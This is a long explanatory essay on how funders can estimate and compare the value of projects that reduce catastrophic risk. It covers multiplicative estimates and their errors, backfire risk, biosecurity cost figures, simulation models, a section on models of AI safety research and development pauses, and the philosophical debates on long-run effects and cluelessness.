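Suppose R is 2%, f is 0.1%, s is 50%, u is 20% and the grant costs $2 million. If the project can't backfire, it lowers the risk by an average of two in a million, or one in a million per million dollars. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the monitor gives so many false alarms that officials ignore a real one, which would raise the risk by 0.1% of its value. That halves the expected benefit. At 10% the expected benefit is zero, because the project has only a 10% chance of helping (0.5 × 0.2), and above 10% the project does harm on average.

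An error in R makes the effect look too large or too small, but it can't change the sign. An error in b can.

Errors in a product are easiest to follow in natural logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. A standard deviation of 0.67 in logs means a guess is typically wrong by a factor of about two. If R, f, s, u and c all have independent errors of that size, their combined error has a standard deviation of √5 × 0.67, or about 1.5. The true value has roughly a two in three chance of being within a factor of 4.5 of the estimate, and a 95% chance of being within a factor of 19.

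### The price of protection against engineered pandemics

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used this kind of multiplication to compare small biological attacks with human extinction. Their formula is

cost per life-year saved = C / (N × L × R)

Here C is the cost of the protection, N the expected number of events in a century, L the life-years lost in each event, and R the share of the risk that the spending removes (not the risk itself, as in the sewage example).

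Millett and Snyder-Beattie set C at $250 billion, a rough price for keeping the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards for a century. The World Bank had estimated that such standards would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed the same 20% reduction for ordinary attacks but only a 1% reduction in extinction risk, because anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical countermeasures. For L, they assumed that a population of ten billion would otherwise live on Earth for another 1.6 million years, which gives about 10¹⁶ life-years.

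They estimated the chance of extinction in three ways. The first was an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The second started with the yearly chance that an accident in an American laboratory causes a pandemic, which they took from Gryphon's report as 0.002% to 0.1%. They doubled this range to include deliberate misuse, quadrupled the result to include other countries, and assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". The starting range is also unreliable, because Gryphon lacked the data to estimate absolute risks well.

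The third method used a power law to extrapolate from past attacks and wars. For terrorism, the chance that an attack kills more than five billion people is (5 billion)^−0.5, or 0.000014. With one attack a year and a 10% chance that that many deaths would lead to extinction, the yearly risk is 1.4 in a million. An exponent of 0.6 instead of 0.5 would make the yearly risk about nine times smaller.

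| Basis of the risk estimate | Chance of extinction in a century | Cost per life-year | Cost per life-year, discounted at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Laboratory accidents and misuse | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Power law | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

By the same formula, protection against attacks that kill tens of thousands of people costs $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year, and protection against smaller attacks costs more. Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude that preventing extinction is at least 100 times as cost-effective as standard biosecurity measures.

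The rows differ only in the chance of extinction, and the highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest. The number of future people also has a huge influence. Discounting later lives makes extinction prevention look between a thousand and a hundred thousand times less cost-effective. That matters to a government deciding how much to spend on survival, but it doesn't help a funder decide which project lowers the risk of extinction most. Without L, the same inputs imply that a million dollars lowers the century's risk of extinction by between one chance in 16 trillion and one in 1.25 billion.

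The 1% reduction gets much less attention than the size of the risk, although it is the only input about what the money achieves. No trial or historical record supports it. If better health systems removed only 0.1% of the risk, every extinction figure in the table would be ten times worse.

### Simulating the uncertainty

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, released a model in 2023 that covers global health, animal welfare and existential risk. It measures effects in healthy years of life per $1,000. Users choose a probability distribution for each input instead of a single number. The software draws a value at random from each distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this 150,000 times.

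In each draw, the software also randomly selects whether the project works, fails or backfires. In its existential-risk model, a project affects the risk for a few decades at most. In most draws, no catastrophe happens in that time, or one happens despite the project, so the money achieves nothing. In a few draws the project prevents human extinction, and in a few others it causes it.

When Rethink Priorities allowed for a very long future, the average result swung between positive and negative from one run of 150,000 draws to the next, and stabilized only after billions of draws. To see why, consider a simplified project that prevents extinction in one draw in 50,000 and causes it in one in 100,000. A typical run would contain three draws of the first kind and one or two of the second. If the futures differ in size by factors of thousands, the average depends almost entirely on the draw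 with the largest future. In about a third of runs, the project will have caused extinction in that draw, so a beneficial project will look harmful.

In this model, the value of reducing existential risk depends largely on how long humanity's successors survive and how fast they spread through space, neither of which is a fact about the project being evaluated. By default, the model counts only the next thousand years and limits the population to what the Earth can support. These limits remove the most extreme results, but they make the answer depend heavily on the choice of a thousand years.

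The model also draws each input independently. Rethink Priorities points out that if projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would spread quickly, the expected value of reducing existential risk could be very negative. Nobody has shown that such a link exists, though few people have looked for one.

A newer version recommends how to divide donors' money between funds. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, it allocates an assumed $200 million in $2 million steps, lowering each fund's cost-effectiveness as the fund receives more. Some settings give less weight to the most favourable 2.5% of simulated outcomes, so a few extreme draws can't decide the result. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the 2.5% cutoff is a judgement call and that a different one would have changed the recommendations. It also warns that small changes in how total extinction risk is divided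 between AI, biology and nuclear war can shift a significant part of the money. Yet Ord and the superforecasters differ by a factor of about 200 on the ratio of nuclear to biological risk.

### Returns when nobody knows how hard a problem is

The chance of success, s, depends on how much money a problem has already received. In 2014 the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt began a series of posts on how to estimate s when we have very little idea how hard the problem is. His examples include economical fusion power and the Goldbach conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers.

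Suppose that researchers will solve a problem once total spending reaches some amount D. We know only that D lies between $1 million and $1 billion. If we have no idea even of its order of magnitude, we might think D as likely to fall between $1 million and $2 million as between $400 million and $800 million. The chance of success by the time spending reaches X is then

P(X) = ln(X / $1 million) / ln($1 billion / $1 million)

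Every doubling of spending adds the same amount to the chance of success, ln 2 / ln 1,000, or about 10 percentage points. This is why Cotton-Barratt argues that expected benefits often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. Going from $10 million to $11 million adds 1.4 percentage points, while going from $100 million to $101 million adds only 0.14. If a funder knows that the earlier money failed, which rules out the easier possibilities, the next million has a 2.1% chance of success after $10 million and a 0.43% chance after $100 million, still almost a fivefold drop.

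Cotton-Barratt extends the argument from single problems to whole research fields, which contain many one-off problems of different difficulty. This gives funders a reason to favour neglected fields. If two fields are otherwise alike but one has had a tenth as much funding as the other, the next dollar should achieve about ten times as much in the less-funded field. Funders also need to compare what would happen with and without the extra investment.

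The logarithmic rule is only an approximation. The Global Priorities Project's version of the argument notes that beliefs can't be flat over every possible difficulty, because the probabilities wouldn't add up to one. If a project includes a routine task that costs $1,000, the first $999 can't finish it. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* adds that some costs are linear, like paying people to haul away rubbish, and that some problems may have no solution. Returns can also be worse than logarithmic. According to *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, if lines of inquiry differ enormously in promise, researchers may approach a limit that further effort can't pass.

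### Measuring safety knowledge by the hazard it removes

Solving a research problem lowers the risk of catastrophe only if the solution affects the hazard. The economist Li Gan built this link directly into a set of models of AI development. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measures safety knowledge, S, by the hazard it removes:

hazard with the knowledge = hazard without it × e^(−S)

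Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves the hazard, and adding it again leaves a quarter of the original hazard. S is an ideal unit for our purposes because a funder could use a project's contribution to S to calculate exactly how much the project reduces the hazard.

The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An AI company divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger systems, and safety research, which usually gets 5%. In the main scenario, a month of safety research at that share adds 0.086 to S, which cuts every later hazard by 8.3%. A year of it reduces every later hazard to about 36% of what it would otherwise be.

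Gan fitted these figures to the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals, rather than to observations of safety research. In its worked example, the group puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development takes 18 months at full speed, and at about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats the second case as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues.

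A probability P corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − P), so 75% becomes 1.386 and 40% becomes 0.511. The pause itself adds 0.018, because even the first system is slightly dangerous. The share of the original hazard that remains after a year of research must therefore be

(0.511 − 0.018) / 1.386 ≈ 0.356

The monthly figure of 8.3% depends on the AI Futures Project's guess of 40%. With a guess of 60%, the same calculation would give 3.6% a month. Gan states that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

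He then asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the hazard below 4.9% a month and to delay development by no more than a year, which is roughly how long a rival country would need to catch up. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research would have to halve it about 5.8 times. At the fitted productivity, a company that put all its computing power into safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in total, which is within the 30 months available. If research were half as productive, the halvings would take more than 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of the promises.

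| Productivity of safety research, relative to the fitted value | What Gan finds |
|---|---|
| 0 | Minimum shares of computing power for safety and customers raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points |
| Below 0.57 | No policy can keep both promises |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | The model doesn't settle whether any policy can |
| 0.69 | One policy keeps both, leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and costs customers 13% of the value of five years of AI services |
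| 1 | A cheaper version also leaves about 8%, and costs customers 4.1% |

In the policy that works, the company spends up to a year on safety research alone and then resumes its original development path. By then it has much more computing power, so it can develop new systems at the original speed with a smaller share of that power and use some of the rest for safety. When safety research achieves nothing, slowing development with minimum shares does harm, because the company uses dangerous systems for longer without making them safer.

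A change in productivity of less than a factor of two is therefore enough to change the regulator's options completely, and an estimate of something nobody has measured could easily be wrong by more than that. The results also assume that lessons from early systems still apply to later ones. If half of this knowledge becomes useless as systems improve, the policy needs productivity to be higher than the fitted value. A companion paper on competing companies, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), labels each input as a judgement, an assumption or a fitted value. If the 40% judgement rises above about 49%, that paper's model can no longer explain why the companies would race as fast as it assumes.

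### Choosing between two estimates

Suppose the foundation's estimate for project A is three times its estimate for project B. Each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 in logs, as in the five-factor example. The error in the difference between the two is then 1.5 × √2, or about 2.12. If the foundation knows nothing else about the projects, the probability that A is truly better is

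Φ(ln 3 / 2.12) = Φ(0.52) ≈ 70%

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity is less than x standard deviations above its mean. For 95% confidence, A's estimate would have to be about 33 times B's. A 70% chance of choosing correctly is still better than a coin toss, and slightly better than the 65% that individual experts managed in Otis's study of policy experiments.

The odds improve if the two projects share a source of error. Suppose A and B are rival sewage monitors, and most of the uncertainty about each concerns the yearly chance of a pandemic. The shared error has a standard deviation of 1.41, and each project also has an error of its own of 0.5. Each estimate is as uncertain as before, since √(1.41² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.5. But the shared error cancels when the foundation compares the two, so only the separate errors matter for the ranking:

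Φ(ln 3 / (0.5 × √2)) = Φ(1.55) ≈ 94%

The foundation can therefore be fairly sure which monitor is better while having little idea how much good either will do. The $250 billion in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation cancels in the same way. They note that a cheaper measure with similar effects on every threat would lower all the costs without changing how the threats rank.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from research on stronger systems. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance without this policy is 25%, it falls to 14%. The benefit is more than twice as large in the first case, but research becomes the cheaper source at the same point in both. That point depends on other inputs, such as how much a cut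 in research delays progress.

Fewer shared errors cancel out when a ranking compares work in different fields. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* compares preparing for the loss of electricity or industry with work on the safety of artificial general intelligence. It uses two models, and the average cost-effectiveness in the first is about 300 times that in the second. Both still give similar confidence that preparing for a loss of industry is the better use of extra money at present, because the second model's results are also less spread out. But the models give different rankings within the field. In the first model, preparing for a 10% loss of industry is about as cost-effective as preparing for a global loss, while in the second it is about 30 times less cost-effective.

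### Why high estimates should be discounted

A funder who picks the project with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, even if the estimates aren't biased, because the highest estimate is likely to be too high. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. If ten projects are equally good and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5 in natural logs, the highest estimate will typically be about ten times the true value.

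In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that donors shouldn't take such estimates literally. They should combine each estimate with a prior, which is what they would have believed about the project before seeing the calculation. If the prior and the error both have normal distributions in logs, the estimate gets a weight of

prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

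Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds of projects are within a factor of 2.7 of the typical one. With an error of 1.5, the weight is 1 / (1 + 2.25), or about 0.31. A project with an estimate of 100 times the typical value should then be worth about

100^0.31 ≈ 4 times the typical project

This discount brings two estimates with equally large errors closer together without changing their order. A's threefold advantage over B shrinks to about 1.4, and the probability that A is better falls from 70% to 61%. The order can change when one estimate is much less reliable than the other. With the same prior, an estimate that a speculative project is 100 times as good as the typical project, with an error of 3, shrinks to about 1.6 times. An estimate of 5 times for a well-studied project, with an error of 0.5, shrinks only to 3.6, so the well-studied project is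 the better choice.

The discount depends heavily on the prior. If the prior's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the estimate of 100 would shrink to 19 instead of 4. A charity that distributes medicine can base its prior on the results of many earlier trials, but no such record exists for catastrophic risk. Someone who thinks that a few projects are thousands of times better than the rest could reasonably choose a much wider prior.

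Estimates of distant effects should be discounted more if their errors grow with time. In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, Bernard tried to measure that growth using surrogate index predictions for eight trials in development economics, with horizons of 1 to 20 years. To separate the effect of distance from that of difficulty, he compared predictions of the same result made from different years, such as predictions of a deworming programme's tenth-year effect made from the second year and from the sixth.

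After Bernard corrected for the method's average bias, the squared error grew by only 0.0009 a year, measured in squared standard deviations. His prior had a variance of 0.054. If the error keeps growing at that rate, a prediction 50 years ahead gets a weight of about 55%. The weight would fall to 10% for a prediction 561 years ahead and to 1% for one 6,168 years ahead.

These figures are much less certain than they look. The 95% interval for the yearly growth runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are consistent with no growth. When Bernard let the growth speed up or slow down over time, the weight took between 68 and 13,276 years to reach 10%. The trials were also of cash grants, psychotherapy and similar programmes. For a project that only has to work until a danger passes, the discount applies mainly to the value of the distant future and is little help in judging whether the project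 lowers the risk.

### What rough models are good for

A funder who chooses by instinct instead of using these calculations still has to guess how large a risk is and whether anyone will use the results, but nobody else can see those guesses. Rethink Priorities argues that explicit models are more reliable than intuition for important decisions about money, because informal reasoning often hides the same problems and adds new ones. For catastrophic risk, nobody has the outcome data to test whether models lead to better choices.

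Explicit assumptions make mistakes easier to find. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that even their low, discounted estimates favour work on the largest biological risks over work on small attacks. Their numbers only partly support this. At the pessimistic end, preventing extinction costs $16 million per life-year, while protection against attacks that kill tens of thousands costs at most $2.5 million. Discounting would barely change the second figure if the costs and deaths were spread evenly over the century. Readers can check this easily because the inputs are in a table.

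Rough models can also rule options out, because a project can't remove more risk than exists. Undiscovered asteroids more than a kilometre across have about a one in 50,000 chance of hitting the Earth in the next century. Even a perfect programme to find and deflect them would lower the century's risk by only 0.002 percentage points. A project that removed a thousandth of a 5% risk would reduce risk by more than twice as much. If it also cost less, the funder could choose it without a precise estimate of either effect.

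A model can also show which uncertainty to investigate first. Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommend more research on the size of biological risks before anyone spends large sums based on unreliable estimates. For the sewage monitor, a better estimate of the chance of a pandemic would change the size of the benefit but not its sign. But the grant keeps four fifths of its benefit if the chance of backfiring is 2%, and does harm if it is 15%. The foundation should therefore start by finding out how health officials respond to false alarms.

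## Whether long-run effects fade or cannot be known

Suppose the foundation concludes that health officials would still act on a real alarm after a few false ones, so the sewage monitor probably lowers the risk of a catastrophic pandemic. One remaining objection is that later events may cancel the benefit, perhaps within decades. Another is that the grant may have other, much larger effects that nobody can weigh, so its total effect could be good or bad. A funder can accept either objection and reject the other.

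### How long an effect lasts

The simplest model of fading gives every year the same chance r that some event cancels the effect. The effect then survives t years with probability (1 − r)ᵗ, and adding these probabilities over all years gives its expected duration:

1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1 / r

If r is 1%, the effect lasts a century on average, though it has about an even chance of disappearing within 69 years.

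Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* uses a continuous version of this model. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the far future. Tarsney tests it by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would add about 10,000 healthy years of life. Research on pandemics would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, and he counts only the benefits that come after those thousand years.

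Two kinds of event can cancel the research's effect. A later catastrophe might destroy humanity anyway, or another intelligent species might evolve or arrive from space and take humanity's place. After either event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. If p is the increase in the chance of survival and v is the value of each later year, the research is worth roughly

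p × v / r

Tarsney chooses a deliberately low p. He assumes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point if it spent all its working hours on the problem for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of those hours, so p is one in 50 trillion, lower than the lowest figure implied by Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates. For v he uses six billion healthy years of life, about what the world produces now. With these values, the research beats the health programmes only if r is below 0.0000012% a year. The threshold is much easier to meet if humanity spreads to other stars, because the number of people who benefit keeps growing.

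| Assumptions | Research is better if r is below | Average duration at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth | 0.0000012% a year | 83 million years |
| Humanity settles other stars at a tenth of the speed of light | 0.0135% a year | 7,400 years |
| Humanity stays in the solar system, but p is one in ten billion and v is 100 times higher | 0.6% a year | 170 years |

Nobody knows r, and that uncertainty favours the research. Suppose there is a 99% chance that r is 1% a year and a 1% chance that it is one in a million. The expected duration is

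0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,099 years

Almost all of this comes from the unlikely case. Similarly, Tarsney finds that a one-in-a-million chance that space settlement occurs and r is one in a million is enough to make the research about 47 times as valuable as the health programmes.

Tarsney is uneasy about this result because it could depend on assumptions that have a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let such tiny chances of enormous benefits decide everything. One reviewer of the paper suggested that two of the more optimistic assumptions about space settlement might have probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thought that was overconfident, but conceded that the evidence doesn't clearly rule out a probability that low.

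Whether to accept fanaticism is a question about what people ought to do, but measurement depends on r, which varies with the type of project. A project makes a lasting difference only if the improvement persists and would not have happened without the project. Work that prevents extinction meets the second condition well, because humanity could not recover from extinction. A new institution often meets neither condition, because a later government may abolish it and someone else might have founded it anyway. Tarsney therefore expects r to be higher for reforms of institutions or values than for work that prevents extinction.

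Researchers can measure part of r for institutions. For example, if 30 of 100 disease-monitoring agencies closed within 20 years, the closure rate would be about 1.8% a year and the average lifetime about 56 years. These figures wouldn't show how soon someone else would have founded a similar agency, or whether the rate would stay the same for a thousand years.

### When later centuries stay dangerous

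Even if a project prevents extinction this century, humanity could die out in the next one. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this makes reducing existential risk much less valuable than many people think, especially if they believe the risk is high.

His simplest model gives every century the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. Let V be the expected value of the future. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, gains v, and then faces the same future again:

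V = (1 − r)(v + V), and therefore v + V = v / r

A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by f × r. The project's value is

(f × r) × (v / r) = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving it is worth half a century of human life whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and removing it entirely would be worth only one extra century. But a cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth 100 times less if the risk is 20% per century than if it is 0.2%, because a more dangerous world has a shorter expected future.

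Thorstad's conclusion holds up fairly well even if later centuries are more valuable than this one. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century when the risk is 20%, and almost 50,000 times when it is 0.2%.

The main reply is that humanity may be living through an unusually dangerous period, which Thorstad calls the time of perils. Suppose the danger lasts N centuries and the risk then falls to a low level s. The project raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r, and humanity must still survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries to reach the safe future. Most of the project's value is then

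f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s) / s

The table gives Thorstad's figures for a project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century. The values are multiples of the value of the present century.

| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
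| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The reply therefore works only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low, and Thorstad doubts both. People who think that risk is high today usually blame new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful. Some hope that humanity will become wiser, but he finds few details about how this would cut risk so sharply. For example, if all countries united, their government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as India's or China's does now, since each country has over 15% of the world's population. Even for a country with 5%, the increase would be only twentyfold, which he considers far too little.

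Thorstad gives more weight to Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that richer societies will spend more on safety as extra consumption becomes less valuable to them. But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists blame technology, and it assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at only one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for all causes. Thorstad doesn't examine the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period.

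*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the long-run risk may be much lower than he assumes even if it is constant. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and Yew-Kwang Ng thought that was at least ten times too high. Humanity's expected survival time is 1,000 years at a risk of 0.1% a year and 10,000 years at 0.01%. If both rates are equally credible, the expected survival time is the average of the two, or 5,500 years. Averaging the rates first would give only about 1,800 years. Tarsney thinks that a dangerous period could plausibly be over within the thousand years before his calculation starts.

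This dispute matters a great deal to someone choosing between reducing extinction risk and fighting poverty, but much less to a funder comparing two projects that lower extinction risk in the same decade, because surviving that decade is worth the same whichever project helps achieve it.

### A temporary cut and a permanent one

The dispute does matter when one project lowers the annual risk of extinction for a few years and another lowers it permanently. Suppose that risk is 0.1% and a project cuts it by a tenth, to 0.09%.

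| How long the cut lasts | Expected years until extinction |
|---|---|
| No cut | 1,000 |
| Ten years | 1,001 |
| Until some event cancels it, with a 1% chance each year | 1,009 |
| Permanently | 1,111 |

A permanent cut adds about 111 years, while a ten-year cut adds only one. The ten-year cut adds more than one year if the danger is temporary, because its benefit can then continue after the safeguard ends.

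Whether a cut in risk is permanent also matters more in a safer world. In Thorstad's simplest model, a project that cuts the risk by a fraction f in every century is worth f / (1 − f) × v / r, where v is the value of one century and r is the risk per century. If the project cuts the risk by a tenth and the risk is 20% per century, it is worth 0.56 centuries, compared with 0.1 for the same cut in this century alone. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the permanent cut is worth 111 centuries.

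### Effects that cancel and effects that do not

Even if an effect never fades, we may have no way to tell whether it is good. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used this worry to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. According to *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), his objection is that we are almost entirely clueless about the actual consequences of our actions.

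If you stop a stranger to ask for directions, he gets home a minute later, and he and his partner may conceive a different child that night. Over several centuries, that child's descendants could include a dictator, or a scientist who prevents a war. These consequences could easily outweigh everything you can foresee. If they determine whether you acted rightly, you can't know whether you should have asked.

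Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that such cases are not a problem. You have no reason to think that asking is more likely to produce a dictator than not asking, so the unknown consequences cancel out in expectation, though not in fact. You can therefore decide based on the foreseeable ones. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

In cases of complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and no obvious way to weigh them. A sewage monitor might give governments practice in working together, which could help them handle other dangers. It might also help a repressive government track its citizens and stay in power for centuries. These possibilities aren't symmetrical, so they may not cancel out. Scientists who disagree about experiments on dangerous pathogens face the same difficulty, because each side can point to a specific way the work could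 help or harm.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* denies that this distinction holds and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. The distinction does seem to be a matter of degree, since a person who thinks longer about asking for directions might find a slight reason to think it would do more good than harm.

The foundation is asking whether a project lowers the probability of catastrophe, which is a narrower question than Lenman's about whether all the consequences will be good. A funder could be confident that the monitor prevents extinction and still be unsure whether the next million years will contain more happiness than suffering. But the narrower question has some of the same problem, because the monitor's indirect effects on politics or wealth could change the risk of war by more than the monitor changes the risk of a pandemic.

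### When a range of probabilities leaves the sign open

Some philosophers represent beliefs about such questions by a set of probabilities instead of a single number. The set includes every probability that the evidence gives no good reason to exclude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes this approach and its long history.

Suppose a team wants to publish a database of mutations that help animal viruses spread between people. If vaccine makers use it, the century's risk of catastrophe falls by ten in a million. If someone uses it to build a weapon, the risk rises by 1,000 in a million. With q for the chance of use and m for the chance of misuse, the expected reduction in risk, per million, is

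10q − 1,000m

The evidence supports any q between 20% and 40% and any m between 0.1% and 1%. The team could also allow only approved laboratories access, which would halve the chance of misuse without affecting the chance of use.

| Chance of use | Chance of misuse if access is open | Reduction in risk with open access, per million | Reduction with restricted access, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
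| 40% | 0.1% | +3 | +3.5 |
| 30% | 0.2% | +1 | +2 |
| 20% | 1% | −8 | −3 |

The open database lowers the risk under some admissible probabilities and raises it under others, which is different from having no effect. If the team added a feature that was certain to lower the risk by another one in a million, the range would move from between −8 and +3 to between −7 and +4, and the database could still either lower or raise the risk. If the database and no database were exactly equal, the same feature would make the database the better choice.

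*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019, a working paper published as an article in 2021) combines this kind of deep uncertainty with a decision rule called maximality. Under this rule, you should prefer one option to another only if it has a higher expected value under every admissible probability, and you may choose any option unless you prefer another to it. A funder who follows the rule can rank the restricted database above the open one without knowing whether either lowers the risk, because the restricted version is better in every case. The funder may publish the restricted version or nothing, but shouldn't publish the open one.

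Mogensen applies the argument to charity. The Against Malaria Foundation saves a child's life for about $5,000, while Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 to grant an ill child's wish. If the long-run effects of saving lives are important enough and hard enough to weigh, donating to Make-A-Wish will be better under some admissible probabilities, though most people would consider the malaria donation clearly better. Mogensen concludes that many of the rankings proposed by effective altruists are in tension with reasonable assumptions about choice under uncertainty.

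The range of probabilities reflects the available evidence, so researchers can try to narrow it by gathering more. In the database example, the sign is certain to be positive if m is below 0.2% and negative if m is above 0.4%. A study of past misuse might show which is true. The maximality rule determines only what a funder may do while the range remains wide.

### Settling on one estimate

A funder could instead pick the most reasonable probability, calculate the expected value, and act on the result. If the funder used the middle row of the table, the open database would give a gain of one in a million. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, notes that Greaves called this approach the "sceptical response" and accepted that it might be correct, while Mogensen suggested that it was naive.

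*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. Suppose you think an event has a chance of between 10% and 90%, and you are offered two bets, one after the other. The first pays you $12 if the event happens and costs you $10 if it doesn't. The second pays $12 if it doesn't happen and costs $10 if it does. Taking both guarantees a profit of $2. But each bet has a negative expected value under some of your probabilities, so maximality lets you refuse both. Someone with any single probability would accept at least one.

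Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga hasn't shown that only precise probabilities meet his standard for a series of choices. People who know that a second bet is coming can also plan to take both, though foundations are rarely offered such a pair of bets.

The database lowers the risk if the chance of misuse is 0.2%, but raises it if the chance is 0.4%. When the evidence can't distinguish these figures, a funder who has to choose one makes the decision arbitrarily. In *Should you go with your best guess*, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that rationality doesn't require a precise answer. He thinks we may have no reason to consider most projects good, bad or exactly neutral for the far future in expectation.

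Lewis's idea of credal fragility is another explanation of why these decisions feel so uncomfortable. A person may have a single best estimate but know that another week of study could easily change it. On that view, the discomfort is a reason to investigate further before spending a lot of money.

Focusing on extinction helps with part of the problem. Because extinction is permanent, preventing it is less likely than most changes to be undone by chance or repeated by someone else. But this doesn't show that a particular project makes extinction less likely. A civilisation may also survive without remaining good. Tarsney considers one that drifts between good and bad political systems for millions of years, so that its expected value is close to zero. He thinks the good and bad parts are unlikely to balance almost exactly. That answers the worry for someone with a single estimate of the expected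 value, but if the estimate is a range that includes zero, it remains unclear whether the value is positive or negative.

### Effects nobody has thought of

The database example lists every way in which the project can help or harm, but a real project's most important effects may include some that nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni calls this problem unawareness. The engineers who introduced CFCs around 1930, for example, couldn't estimate the chance that the chemicals would damage the ozone layer, because nobody had thought of that danger.

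DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, proposes a version of expected value that includes possibilities people haven't imagined. A simplified example shows why this makes comparisons difficult. Suppose the effects we know about would lower the risk by one in a million. There is a 20% chance that something unimagined matters instead, with an average effect anywhere between a reduction of ten in a million and an increase of the same size. The expected reduction, per million, is then between

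0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = +2.8

*Cluelessness*, a later forum post by DiGiovanni with the same title as Greaves's paper, divides the argument into three premises. First, to justify preferring one action to another on impartial grounds, we must in some sense expect that an ideal agent who could add up all the consequences would assign the preferred action a higher expected value. Second, we can't compare those expected values if we understand the possible consequences too vaguely. Third, our understanding is that vague. Together, they imply that we aren't justified in preferring any action to any other on the basis of its total consequences.

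*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* points out that we can sometimes learn indirectly what a better-informed judge would say. For example, a chess player can reasonably trust a computer's move without understanding it, because the computer has a long record of winning. But nobody has a comparable record of predicting effects over a thousand years. DiGiovanni also argues that we can't trust our intuitions to allow for unknown factors precisely enough.

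*The Train to Arbitraryland*, a critique written as a story, argues that the most radical versions of DiGiovanni's conclusion are implausible. One can invent situations in which someone would clearly be justified in preferring one action, and DiGiovanni doesn't specify who the "we" in his conclusion covers. If a doctor understands a treatment well enough to trust her best guess, it also isn't obvious at what point a funder's understanding of a pandemic becomes too vague to do the same.

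The possibility of unimagined effects should widen the margin of error around any estimate of long-run risk. How much to widen it is a guess, and in the example, a range of ±3 instead of ±10 would have kept every value positive. The argument is strongest against claims about the total value of the future, but a claim that a monitor detects a virus five days sooner doesn't depend on imagining every consequence.

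### Setting aside what nobody can weigh

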